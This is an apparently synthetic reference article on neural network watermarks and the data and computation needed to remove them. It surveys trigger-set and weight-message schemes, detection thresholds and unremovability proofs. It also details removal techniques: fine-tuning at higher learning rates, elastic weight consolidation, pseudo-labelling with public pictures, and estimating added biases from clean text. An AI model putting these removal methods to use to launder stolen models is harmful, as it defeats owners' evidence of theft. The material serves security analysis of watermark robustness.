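# Training data access and the cost of removing neural network watermarks

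## Background: watermarks in model weights and what removing one requires

A neural network watermark is a secret signal that the owner of a network puts into its weights or behaviour to recognise copies later. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the network does its task well. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the network. Copying the file takes almost no effort, while producing it takes training examples, computation and expertise. A watermark gives the owner evidence that a suspect model is derived from theirs, but it does not prevent copying.

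A removal attack turns a stolen watermarked model into a useful model that no longer passes the owner's watermark test. Many published attacks need data similar to the model's training data, which owners often keep private. This raises the question of whether withholding the training data is what makes removal difficult.

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases of stolen or unlicensed copies from 2024. In January, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The chief executive of the company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model that an employee of a business partner had leaked. In the other case, the team behind a model called Llama3-V withdrew it after acknowledging that they had built it on another group's model without proper attribution.

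Owners use two main kinds of watermark: a message written into the weights, which they read by inspecting the weights, and a set of chosen answers to secret inputs, which they check by querying the suspect model.

### A message written into the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the written message. They worked with image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The owner picks one layer of the network and averages its filters, the small grids of weights that the layer slides across an image. The averaging yields a list of numbers, w. The owner also draws a secret random matrix, X, with one row for each bit of the message. To read bit j, the owner multiplies every number in w by the matching entry in row j, adds up the products and looks at the sign:

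bⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and bⱼ = 0 otherwise.

The matrix serves as the key, because without it nobody knows which sums to compute.

The owner writes the message into the weights during training. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task, and the owner adds a second term to it: total loss = task loss + λ × message loss. The message loss is large when the sums have the wrong signs, and λ sets how strongly it influences training. Uchida and colleagues wrote 256 bits into a layer whose averaged filters gave 576 numbers. They tested the network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. The marked network misclassified 7.97% of the test pictures, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one. Such networks have far more weights than the task requires, so many settings of the weights do about equally well, and the extra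 term only steers training towards one that also carries the message.

They also tried writing the message into a trained network by changing the weights as little as possible, without accounting for performance on the task. Changing the weights enough to set every bit correctly raised the test error to 10.57%. The experiment tested how owners could add a watermark, but thieves trying to remove one may face the same difficulty, because someone without any examples of the task cannot measure which weight changes do harm.

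To read the message, the owner needs the suspect model's weights, which a thief who runs the copy as an online service never shows. In *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023) consider such access often unrealistic and say this is why tests that only query the model are more popular. Researchers call a check white-box when the owner inspects the weights and black-box when the owner only sends queries.

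### Chosen answers on a trigger set

A trigger set is a collection of secret inputs on which a watermarked model gives answers that its owner chose. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) gave each of 100 abstract images a random label, such as "automobile". They trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, adding two trigger images to every batch of 100. The network gave the chosen answer on all 100 triggers, while a network trained without them did so on only 7. The watermark did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test pictures, which was 93.81% with it and 93.42% without it.

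Other designs add text or noise to ordinary pictures, or use pictures from an unrelated collection. *Neural Dehydration* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) sorts these schemes by whether all the triggers share a single target class or each has its own. The difference matters for attacks that use no data, because a single target class lets the attacker focus the search on one class.

Anyone holding a model could search for 100 unusual inputs after the fact and present them as a watermark, so Adi and colleagues have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment beforehand, which fixes the trigger set without revealing it. Once the owner reveals the images in a dispute, a thief can retrain the copy on exactly those images to remove the watermark.

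Both kinds of watermark can also be used in language models, where the triggers are secret prompts. In work on image classifiers, a "fingerprint" is usually a trait that the model already has and the owner discovers. Xu and colleagues note that papers on language models increasingly use the word for planted triggers as well, and they adopt it as the general term. They distinguish fingerprinting from text watermarking, which marks what a model writes so that readers can trace the text.

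### From a score to a verdict

Since an unmarked network matches a few triggers by chance, the owner needs a decision threshold, the score above which a model counts as a copy. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, tested eleven watermarking schemes and found that the original papers offered no method for setting one. They therefore scored each of 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 networks against each of 100 random keys, with 100 items per key, and fitted a normal curve to the results. They set the threshold so that about one unmarked model in twenty would exceed it. For the scheme of Adi and colleagues, the threshold was 0.1504, or just over 15 triggers in 100.

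A rough calculation gives nearly the same number. With ten classes, guessing matches about 10 triggers in 100, with a standard deviation of 3. The top 5% of a normal curve starts 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, at about 15 matches. For a message in the weights, guessing gets half the bits right, so the threshold rises to 0.58. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, chance matches are so rare that the trigger-set threshold drops to 0.0066, and a model with one match in 100 counts as a copy.

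A false alarm rate of one in twenty is high for an accusation of theft. To lower it, the owner has to raise the threshold, which makes the watermark easier to remove because the thief doesn't have to reduce the score as much.

Lu and colleagues, for example, marked a CIFAR-10 network with 100 triggers of the Adi type. They used 20 unmarked networks to set the threshold at 0.1425, so a network that matches at least 15 triggers counts as a copy. Before the attack, the marked network classified 93.9% of test pictures correctly and matched all 100 triggers. They ran their removal attack with 1,000 labelled pictures, or 2% of the training set. Afterwards the network classified 86.0% correctly and matched about 13 triggers, which is below the threshold for identifying a copy.

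The figure of 13 comes from a conversion that readers of this literature need often. To compare schemes with different thresholds, Lukas and colleagues stretch the scores so that the threshold always sits at 0.5, and Lu and colleagues do the same. With x for the share of triggers matched and θ for the threshold, the rescaled score is

S = (0.5x + 0.5 − θ) / (1 − θ),

with negative values set to zero. Lu and colleagues report a rescaled score of 49.3% after the attack, which corresponds to x ≈ 0.13. On this scale a network that matches no triggers at all still scores about 42%, so a value in the forties does not mean that nearly half the watermark survived.

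A thief could easily get the score below the threshold by setting every weight to zero, as Adi and colleagues remark, but this would destroy the model along with the watermark. Removal therefore counts as successful only if the score falls below the threshold and the model stays useful. Papers define "useful" differently. Lukas and colleagues allow a loss of at most 5 percentage points of accuracy, while Lu and colleagues require at least 90% of the original accuracy. In the example, the minimum accuracy is 88.9% under the first rule and 84.5% under the second, so the attacked network, at 86.0%, meets only the second.

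Lu and colleagues defend the looser rule by noting that their attacker has far less data, 2% of the training set in most experiments, compared with more than 30% for Lukas and colleagues. The reasoning is fair, but the two studies are harder to compare because they differ in both the data available and the accuracy loss allowed. A fall from 93.9% to 86.0% means that errors rise from about 6 in 100 pictures to 14. Whether an attacker would accept that depends on what the copy is for. Overall accuracy can also hide damage to individual classes. Lukas and colleagues point out that an ImageNet model can lose one of its 1,000 classes entirely while its accuracy falls by only about 0.1 points.

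### What the attacker pays in

An attacker needs data and computation to remove a watermark, and the removal lowers the model's accuracy. The natural comparison is the retraining baseline, which is the data and computation needed to train an equally good model without the stolen one. Lukas and colleagues call an attack fast if it takes less than a quarter of the original training time and slow if it takes more than three quarters.

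They also report how much computation the baseline takes. Training their CIFAR-10 classifier took about an hour on a single graphics processor. Training ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet took about 100 hours, or $43 at the cloud prices of the time. They conclude that computation is unlikely to deter anyone. That seems right for image classifiers of this size, though large language models cost vastly more to train. The $43 also excludes the cost of collecting and labelling ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures.

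The binding cost is the resource whose shortage limits removal. Having more of it makes removal easier, while having more of the others does not. For the thief with 1,000 pictures whose copy ended at 86.0% accuracy, data is the binding cost if 10,000 pictures would bring the accuracy back up and another week of computing would not. If longer training would help but more pictures would not, the binding cost is computation. For lost accuracy, "having more" means being willing to accept a worse copy. The binding cost can differ between attacks, and it can shift from data to computation as a thief gets more pictures.

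### Levels of data access

Studies of removal differ most in how much data they grant the attacker. Four levels cover nearly all of them.

| Level | What the thief has besides the stolen weights | Example for a CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled in-distribution | Examples from the same source as the training data, with correct labels | 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures |
| Unlabelled in-distribution | Examples from the same source, without labels | CIFAR-10 pictures that the stolen model has to label |
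| Transfer | Real examples from a different source | 2,000 pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection with other classes |
| None | Nothing | Artificial pictures that the thief derives from the weights |

An attacker can have in-distribution data without having the training set. For attacks that modify the stolen weights, Lukas and colleagues gave two thirds of the training images to the owner and the remaining third to the attacker, so the stolen model had never seen the attacker's images. For attacks that train a new model, which need more data, they gave the attacker all the training images without labels.

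A thief who has only unlabelled data can use the stolen model's predictions as labels, because the model is a good classifier. Lukas and colleagues found that these predicted labels can stand in for correct ones. This works less well with transfer data, because the pictures may not belong to any class the model was trained on. A CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, has no class for bicycles, so it assigns a picture of a bicycle to one of its ten classes. Lu and colleagues suggest that this label noise is why their attacks generally reduce accuracy more with transfer data.

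Withholding the training data therefore puts a thief in the bottom row only if nobody else can supply similar examples.

### Which thieves matter

The thief considered here has the model's weights. Lu and colleagues mention two ways of getting them: downloading a model under a research licence and ignoring the terms, or extracting it from the memory of a device that runs it. By contrast, someone who copies a model through a paid interface sees only its answers, pays for each query and has to train a new model on those answers, while the owner can monitor the queries or falsify some of the replies. A thief with the weights can query the model without limit, read and edit its internals, and start from weights that already work. They can also use any method available to a paying customer, including distillation, which trains a new model to reproduce the outputs of an existing one.

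Some attackers who have a model's weights have no need to remove its watermark. Adi and colleagues observe that an adversary with unlimited computation and unlimited access to correct labels can always train an accurate, unwatermarked model from scratch. Lukas and colleagues limit their attacker's labelled data for this reason, since someone with enough of it would not need to steal a model. Lederer and colleagues list why people copy models: they have too little training data, expertise, time or computing power, or they are unwilling to accept the licence terms or pay the fees. Apart from those who only want to avoid a fee, every attacker worth defending against lacks some resource, so anyone who claims that a watermark resists removal has to specify which resources the attacker lacks.

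The cost of retraining also limits what a thief would spend on removing a watermark, because nobody would pay more to clean a stolen model than to train an equally good one. Withholding the training data raises this limit, since a thief without the examples cannot retrain for $43 and must first collect a dataset. But the higher limit protects the watermark only if removal also becomes more expensive. If an attack works with a few hundred pictures or none, a thief who could never have trained the model can still clean it cheaply.

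## What proofs of unremovability assume the attacker lacks

Experiments can show that particular attacks fail to remove a watermark, but ruling out every attack, including untried ones, requires a proof that assumes some limit on the attacker. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) expresses removal as a logical question about whether there is a network that does as well as the marked one on real data but no longer gives the chosen answers. A tool that checks whether two networks agree can reject candidates one at a time but can never certify that no such network exists. One usually does, because the owner could have trained the same network without the watermark. The protection therefore comes from the difficulty of finding a clean network, which depends on what the attacker has.

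Three formal treatments of unremovability limit the attacker in different ways. Adi and colleagues limit the attacker's time. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) limits the size of the attacker's computation. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) limits what the attacker knows about good text.

### Less time than training takes

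Adi and colleagues limit their attacker's computing time but let it look up the correct label of any input, as often as it likes, so it lacks no data. They note that one could instead give the attacker unlimited computing power and restrict its access to correct labels, or mix the two approaches. They chose to limit time because cryptographic proofs usually do so, and their scheme relies on a cryptographic commitment.

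The theorem rests on a property of the triggers called persistency. Suppose a procedure takes the marked network and, within time t, returns an equally accurate network that no longer gives the chosen answers to the triggers. The triggers are persistent if the same procedure, starting from any other network, even a useless one, also returns an accurate network within time t. The attacker could therefore have obtained an accurate network just as quickly without the stolen weights.

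The proof is by contradiction:

1. Choose a time t far below what training takes, and assume that nobody can produce an accurate network that quickly. Suppose that an attacker nevertheless removes the watermark in about that time.
2. Besides the network, the attacker sees the owner's public commitment to the trigger set. Replace the committed triggers one by one with unrelated ones. The commitment hides its contents, so no replacement noticeably changes how often the attacker succeeds. After the last replacement the commitment has nothing to do with the watermark, and the attacker still succeeds, so the commitment was no help.
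3. The attacker's procedure therefore works from the network alone. By persistency, it also turns a useless network into an accurate one in about time t.
4. This contradicts the assumption in step 1.

The time limit in step 1 is essential because the formal definition of unremovability allows any attacker whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Training also runs in polynomial time in this model, so such an attacker could retrain.

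Adi and colleagues' proof of unremovability depends almost entirely on persistency, which they assume and do not prove for any actual network. Głuch and colleagues list the Adi scheme among those without a formal guarantee of unremovability. The assumption is also demanding, because an attacker starts with a stolen network that already does its task well. Anyone who removes the triggers without losing accuracy, and faster than training from scratch, disproves persistency for that scheme.

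Persistency, where it holds, protects a watermark only against attackers who use less computation than training takes. For the image classifiers that Lukas and colleagues priced, that much computation costs too little to deter a thief. The theorem does not assume that the attacker lacks the training data.

### A circuit too small to learn the task

Głuch and colleagues model the owner and the attacker as circuits of two-input logic gates, and use the number of gates as a proxy for running time. The attacker receives the marked classifier and the owner's queries and must answer them. The watermark counts as unremovable if every attacker below a given size answers more than a fraction 2α of the queries incorrectly, where α is the error rate the task allows. This definition covers attackers who filter or correct the classifier's answers as well as those who change its weights.

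Their main theorem is that every learnable classification task allows at least one of the following: a watermark of this kind, a defence that recognises hostile queries, or an attack whose queries look ordinary and fool every model with comparable resources. Where the watermark exists, it withstands only attackers much smaller than the owner. If the owner uses S gates, the attacker must have fewer than roughly √S / log S, so an owner with a trillion gates is safe only from attackers with well under a million.

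They also construct a watermark for tasks of bounded VC dimension. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight lines that divide a plane into two classes, because lines can produce all eight labellings of a triangle's corners but not all sixteen labellings of any set of four points. Learning a task of VC dimension d to error rate α takes on the order of d/α examples.

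In the construction, the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100d². Exactly d of them are labelled +1 and the rest −1. The owner draws on the order of d/α labelled examples, picks about 1/α of those labelled +1, and trains the classifier to answer −1 on them. In a test, the owner sends either these relabelled inputs or randomly drawn ones, with equal probability. The attacker's circuit has d/100 gates.

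Głuch and colleagues let this attacker draw labelled examples and leave a separate limit on their number to future work. But a circuit cannot read more examples than it has gates, so the limit on circuit size also limits the data. With d = 1 million and α = 0.1, the attacker sees at most 10,000 examples, while the owner draws on the order of 10 million. The proof depends on this gap, because an attacker with so few examples almost certainly has none of the altered inputs. An attacker who had some would notice that the stolen classifier gets them wrong.

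With more data, the result reverses. Głuch and colleagues prove that for any task of bounded VC dimension d, a party with about d log²d / α³ labelled examples can train its own classifier and recognise any batch of queries on which that classifier would err too often. This holds even if the sender of the queries has unlimited computing power.

The construction is weak evidence about real watermarks. An attacker may pass a single test with probability up to 56%, because half of the tests are random inputs. Only one input in 100d has the label +1, so a classifier that always answers −1 is far more accurate than the task requires. An independently trained model would have seen almost none of the altered inputs and would usually answer −1 on them too. Its honest developer would therefore apparently be accused as well, although Głuch and colleagues conclude that such a model would pass the test.

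### Ignorance of the original biases

Christ and colleagues study language models whose weights are public, so their attacker has the same access as someone who stole the model file. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its last layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and each token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The score is the sum of a part that depends on the preceding text and a fixed number called the token's bias.

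To add the watermark, the owner draws a random number for each token from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, and adds it to the token's bias. The list of these numbers, Δ, is the secret key. If b* is the list of original biases and b the list in a suspect model, the detector computes the inner product

(b − b*) · Δ = Σᵢ (bᵢ − b*ᵢ)Δᵢ.

For an unaltered copy, b − b* equals Δ, and the sum is about ε²n, where n is the size of the vocabulary. If the biases are unrelated to Δ, positive and negative terms largely cancel. The owner sets the decision threshold at a fixed fraction of ε²n. The owner can also test a text without seeing the weights, by adding up the entries of Δ for the distinct tokens in it. Tokens whose bias the owner raised appear more often, so text from a marked model tends to score above zero.

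Christ and colleagues define removal as a game. The owner draws a key and marks the original biases. The attacker receives the marked biases and returns altered ones. The attacker wins if the detector no longer finds the watermark and the altered biases lie within a set Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences) of the original biases. This distance stands in for lost quality.

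The crucial assumption is that, after seeing the marked biases, the attacker believes each token's original bias is normally distributed around the marked value with standard deviation ε. The attacker knows how large the owner's changes typically are, but has no information about whether the owner raised or lowered any given token's bias.

Let v be the unknown step from the marked biases back to the originals, and u the change that the attacker makes. The detector's sum then equals

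‖v‖² − u · v.

The first term is about ε²n. Whatever step u the attacker picks, the second term is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation ε‖u‖, because u points in no particular direction relative to v. To cancel ε²n, the attacker needs a step of length about εn, and a lucky choice of u could shorten this only by a factor of about √log n. The owner's step was only about ε√n long. For a fixed ε, embedding the watermark therefore moves the biases by O(√n), and removing it moves them by Ω(n/√log n), where O and Ω mark upper and lower bounds up to constant factors.

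Christ and colleagues experimented on OPT, a family of open models from Meta with a vocabulary of n = 50,272 tokens. For a vocabulary of this size, √n is about 224 and n/√log n is about 12,700 (with logarithms to base 2), so removing the watermark takes a step about 57 times as long as embedding it. Because of the constant factors, this ratio is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. If ε is 0.5, the typical change to a bias would grow from 0.5 to about 28. Raising a token's score by 28 multiplies its odds by more than a trillion, which would make the model's text useless.

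The argument depends on the attacker not knowing the original biases. An attacker with these beliefs would fail even with unlimited computing power, but one who knew the original biases could restore them exactly and lose no quality.

Euclidean distance is an imperfect measure of quality. Adding the same large number to every bias moves the biases far from their original values but leaves every probability unchanged, because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores.

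The proof for detection from text is narrower, covering only attackers who change nothing but the last layer's biases. Christ and colleagues argue that an attacker who succeeded by changing other weights could use the resulting model to learn which biases to change, but leave a proof to future work. They also assume that the model spreads its probability fairly evenly over the plausible next tokens, and that the attacker's changes barely affect the total by which the model divides to get probabilities. Abdalla and Vershynin (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, consider these two assumptions hard to verify and call the theoretical evidence "partially rigorous".

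The guarantee is also weak for short texts. Christ and colleagues show that the detector misses at most a fraction exp(−ε⁴T) of marked texts, where T is the number of distinct tokens. With ε = 0.3 and T = 100, the bound allows the detector to miss 44% of marked texts, and most responses in their experiments had fewer than 100 distinct tokens.

Those experiments used two versions of OPT, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights, to write stories, essays and code of up to 300 tokens. Christ and colleagues counted only responses with at least 20 distinct tokens. Without an attack, the text detector recognised at least 80% of the smaller model's responses once ε reached 0.5.

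To simulate removal from the larger model, they added further random noise to the biases, with a standard deviation of one, two or five times ε. A second language model graded the text out of 100, and unmarked text averaged about 60. With noise equal to ε, detection stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more. At ε = 1, with noise of twice ε, the quality score fell to zero while the detector still detected the watermark in at least half of the responses. With noise of five times ε, almost no quality remained for ε of 0.6 or more. This attacker changes the biases blindly, as the theorem assumes, and uses no clean text.

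### How much text reveals the owner's changes

Some attackers know the original biases without any text. *OpenMarkX* (2025) points out that many open models have no biases in the last layer, which makes added ones easy to find and remove. The attacker knows that every original value was zero. If the owner marked a model whose original weights are public, the attacker can compare the two versions. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) accepts this limit for its watermark, which changes the weights of the last layer and works only if the owner keeps the original layer private.

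Other attackers can estimate the biases from text. Bakshi and colleagues compare the watermark of Christ and colleagues to a fixed list of favoured tokens, which researchers have already shown how to reverse-engineer. The biases are the same in every context, so they show up in averages. An attacker can run the marked model over clean text and compare each token's average predicted probability with its actual frequency. If the owner raised a token's bias, the model predicts that token too often, and the attacker lowers the bias until the average probability matches the frequency.

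The following calculation, which is this reference's own, estimates how much text this takes. In N tokens of clean text, a token of probability p appears about Np times, give or take √(Np). The text therefore fixes its frequency to a relative error of about 1/√(Np). A small shift of ε in the bias changes the token's probability by a factor of about 1 + ε. The shift becomes visible when the relative error falls below ε, which happens when

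N > 1/(pε²).

With p = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 0.1, this is ten million tokens. Such a token is fairly ordinary, since the average probability in OPT's vocabulary is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The number falls quickly as the watermark gets stronger:

| Probability of the token | Clean text needed at ε = 0.1 | Clean text needed at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 100,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 million | 40,000 |
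| 10⁻⁵ | 10 million | 400,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 million | 4 million |

An owner who raises ε to make detection more reliable also makes the changes easier to estimate. How much of the table the attacker must correct depends on the detector. The text detector counts only tokens that appear in the text, so correcting the common ones removes much of the signal it measures. The weight detector counts rare and common tokens equally, so the attacker has to correct a large share of the vocabulary.

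The computation required is small. Running a model with 6.7 billion weights over ten million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A graphics processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 20 minutes.

Among other simplifications, the calculation ignores how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are. When one token's probability is close to 100%, a shift in the bias barely changes it. If a token appears only where the model gives it a probability of 90%, as the second half of a long word might, the attacker needs about ten times as much text.

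It also assumes that the clean text comes from the same source as the training data. If a token is 20% more common in the attacker's text, the estimate of its bias will be off by about 0.2 however much text the attacker collects. This error is unrelated to the secret key, so it should make the copy worse without preserving the watermark. Finally, the original model has to match the frequencies of ordinary text. A model further trained to follow instructions may not, and its owner may have the only suitable text.

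Experiments are in line with the estimate but do not test it directly. Bakshi and colleagues weakened the watermark of Christ and colleagues by fine-tuning the language model Llama-2-7B on about 60 million tokens of public web text. They also tried a cruder attack on their own watermark, resetting the whole last layer and retraining it on 800 million tokens, but this raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 15.1 to 351.7. Resetting the layer discards more than a hundred million working weights, whereas correcting the biases means adjusting one number per token in the vocabulary.

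Public corpora contain trillions of tokens, so few attackers of a model trained on ordinary web text know as little as the theorem of Christ and colleagues assumes. The assumption is more plausible for a model trained on text that nobody else can obtain, such as a company's internal records.

### A theorem that limits time and samples together

Abdalla and Vershynin propose a watermark that draws new random changes at every token, so an attacker cannot find them by averaging over text. The changes come from two overlapping normal distributions whose centres differ slightly on a secret set of k tokens. To remove the watermark, the attacker must work out the difference between the centres. They rely on a conjecture from theoretical computer science that no efficient procedure can do this with fewer than about k² samples of the changes. With unlimited time, about k log n samples would be enough.

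An attacker is therefore short of either computation or data, and can make up for a lack of one with more of the other. But the theorem applies only if the number of samples stays far below the size of the vocabulary. For OPT, the text must be much shorter than 50,000 tokens, while even the smaller of the two estimates above for an ordinary token was 400,000.

It is also unclear how the scheme would work for a stolen file of weights. Fixed biases cannot supply new random changes at every token, so something else has to add them. A thief who controls how the model runs could skip that step.

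## Fine-tuning with part of the training data or with public substitutes

A thief usually tries to remove a watermark by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model, generally on far fewer examples than the owner used. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups measured how many examples this takes for small image classifiers. Most gave the thief between 0.6% and 80% of the training set. On the easiest tasks, a thief could replace nearly all the labelled training data with unlabelled public pictures, but on a harder task doing so lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points.

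### Why fine-tuning needs examples

Training moves each weight in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if the weight increased. It then moves the weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

The learning rate is a number that the person training the model chooses.

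A watermarked classifier uses the same weights to classify ordinary inputs and to produce its trigger responses, so a large change to the weights damages both abilities. If the thief then trains the model on clean examples, it regains its accuracy on ordinary inputs but not its trigger responses, because the clean examples don't exercise them. The thief needs data only for this retraining, and could do the initial damage without any, for instance by adding random noise to the weights.

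### Why early tests found watermarks robust

When Adi and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of their marked networks, the watermark survived. Watermarks also survived in other early tests, even when the attacker had all of the owner's clean training data, so a shortage of data cannot explain their survival.

Chen, Ding and colleagues traced the failures to the learning rate in *REFIT* (2021, first released in 2019). Adi and colleagues had fine-tuned at 0.001, a hundredth of the original training's starting rate. A trained network already classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, so the gradients are small, and a small learning rate then barely changes the weights.

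To check this, Chen and colleagues put the same kind of watermark into CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks and fine-tuned them with a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and doubled every 20 epochs (passes through the examples). Fine-tuning had almost no effect at around 0.001 and a noticeable one near 0.005, but removing the watermark took a higher rate still. After each doubling, accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped and then recovered, while accuracy on the triggers kept falling. In their main experiments, they typically started at about 0.05 and gradually lowered the rate.

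A thief cannot see the trigger score, so does not know when the learning rate is high enough. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing a starting rate that clearly lowers accuracy within the first few steps, as a sign that the weights have moved far enough. For their published results, however, they tuned the settings separately for each watermark, which takes more information than a thief would have. The best starting rates ranged from 0.003 to 0.15. They say 0.05 works fairly well in all cases, but a cautious thief would probably lose somewhat more accuracy than they report.

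Some recent tests still use the low learning rate. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) proposes a watermark that stores a message in the network's weights. It fine-tunes the marked networks for up to 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 and finds the watermark intact every time. It concludes that fine-tuning cannot remove the watermark, but it tested only fine-tuning at this low rate.

### How much labelled data the repair takes

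Chen and colleagues attacked ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, with four watermarks:

- **Text pattern:** the owner pastes the same text into many pictures and labels them all as one class.
- **Abstract images:** these are the 100 randomly labelled triggers of Adi and colleagues.
- **Exponential weighting:** the owner gives ordinary training pictures wrong labels, and trains the network in a way that shrinks small weights relative to large ones.
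- **Adversarial pictures:** the owner adds faint disturbances, calculated to confuse the network, and trains it to give the correct labels anyway.

An unmarked network gets about half of the adversarial pictures right, so the decision threshold for the watermark that uses them was 58%. For the other watermarks, the threshold was 20% on CIFAR-10, 10% on CIFAR-100 and 3% on ImageNet32, a copy of ImageNet with pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The ImageNet32 networks learned only the first 500 classes, which have about 640,000 training pictures. In every result below, the trigger score ended below the threshold.

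For the abstract images, test accuracy depended on the thief's labelled data as follows. "Best variant" includes two refinements described below.

| Task (accuracy of the marked network) | Labelled pictures | New network trained on them alone | Stolen network, plain fine-tuning | Stolen network, best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (93.6%) | 10,000 (20%) | 87.4% | 91.2% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40,000 (80%) | 93.0% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
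| CIFAR-100 (73.4%) | 10,000 (20%) | 56.7% | 68.6% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40,000 (80%) | 71.7% | 73.6% | 74.0% |
| ImageNet32 (60.0%) | 128,000 (20%) | 42.5% | 53.1% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet32 | 320,000 (50%) | 53.6% | 57.9% | 59.1% |

With 80% of the training set, plain fine-tuning removed all four watermarks on both CIFAR tasks and left the networks slightly more accurate than before. But a thief with that much data has little reason to steal a network, since a new CIFAR-10 network trained on the same images reaches 93.0% accuracy. The cases with 20% matter more because the stolen network, even after watermark removal, is more accurate than a new one trained on the same data, by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and about 14 on the other two tasks.

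### Protecting the weights that matter

The first refinement, elastic weight consolidation, limits the damage. Its inventors designed it to let a network learn a new task without forgetting an old one. It adds a penalty to the loss:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value in the stolen network, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures how strongly the weight affects the network's predictions:

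Fᵢ = E[(∂ log f(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²],

where f(y|x) is the probability that the stolen network gives to label y for picture x. The average runs over example pictures, with labels drawn from those probabilities. If a small change in a weight alters the predictions a lot, Fᵢ is large and the penalty holds the weight near its stolen value. Other weights can move freely.

The original method calculates Fᵢ from the old task's training data. The thief does not have that data and uses the available clean pictures instead. This substitution helps the attack, because data that included the triggers would make the penalty protect the watermark too.

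The penalty can also make training unstable. In one step it moves a weight back by ηλFᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*), where η is the learning rate. Chen and colleagues cap Fᵢ at 1/(λη) so that the penalty never moves the weight past its value in the stolen model.

With 20% of the training set, the penalty recovered 0.7 to 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 to 2.9 on CIFAR-100 for three of the watermarks. It recovered at most 0.3 points for the adversarial pictures, where plain fine-tuning had already done less harm.

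### Public pictures labelled by the stolen model

The other refinement adds unlabelled pictures to the thief's data and labels them with the stolen network's predictions. Ordinary pictures do not contain the triggers, so training on these labels transfers the skill without the watermark. Chen and colleagues used only the top class for each picture. When they tried the network's full outputs instead, the copy tended to match more triggers, perhaps because those outputs carry more information about the watermark.

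The extra pictures came from STL-10, which has 100,000 unlabelled photographs and a set of labelled classes that largely matches CIFAR-10's, and from ImageNet32, used without its labels. When the thief also had 20% of the labelled CIFAR-100 data, these pictures reduced the thief's loss of accuracy from between 2.0 and 6.0 points to between 1.5 and 2.4. The classes that had lost the most accuracy improved the most. In the network with exponential weighting, the five worst classes had accuracies of 34% to 43% after plain fine-tuning and 46% to 56% with the extra pictures.

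Chen and colleagues also tested a thief who has only the unlabelled pictures and none of the original training data. They write that the resulting model's accuracy can come within one point of the original on both CIFAR tasks. Their detailed figures support this for only two of the four watermarks on CIFAR-10. The table shows the accuracy lost, in points, and for the CIFAR tasks it uses the better of the two picture sources.

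| Watermark | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | 0.7 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| Abstract images | 3.2 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| Exponential weighting | 0.3 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Adversarial pictures | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.4 |

Unlabelled pictures alone removed all four watermarks on CIFAR-10, three on CIFAR-100 and none on ImageNet32 under Lukas and colleagues' rule, which allows a loss of at most 5 points.

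On ImageNet32, adding labelled data reduced the loss slowly. For the abstract images, the loss fell from 8.4 points with no labelled pictures to 4.9 with 10% of the training set, 3.0 with 20% and 0.9 with 50%. Chen and colleagues trained until accuracy on the thief's own pictures stopped rising, so the limiting factor was probably data rather than computation. Even so, 10% of the training set was enough to meet the 5-point rule.

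Task difficulty only partly explains the contrast. Both picture sources contain many photographs of things a CIFAR-10 network recognises, such as cars, ships and dogs. For ImageNet32, Chen and colleagues took the unlabelled pictures from the 500 classes the stolen network had never learned, so every label it gave them was wrong. A thief who downloaded photographs of the 500 classes it had learned might have done considerably better.

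To measure what the stolen weights contributed, Chen and colleagues also trained new networks from random weights on the stolen network's labels. For the abstract images on CIFAR-10, a new network trained with STL-10 pictures reached 90.1% accuracy and the fine-tuned stolen network reached 90.5%, so the stolen weights added little once the thief had changed them enough to remove the watermark. On ImageNet32, the new network reached 21.5% and the fine-tuned one 51.7%. On hard tasks, a thief short of data therefore depends on keeping most of the stolen weights intact.

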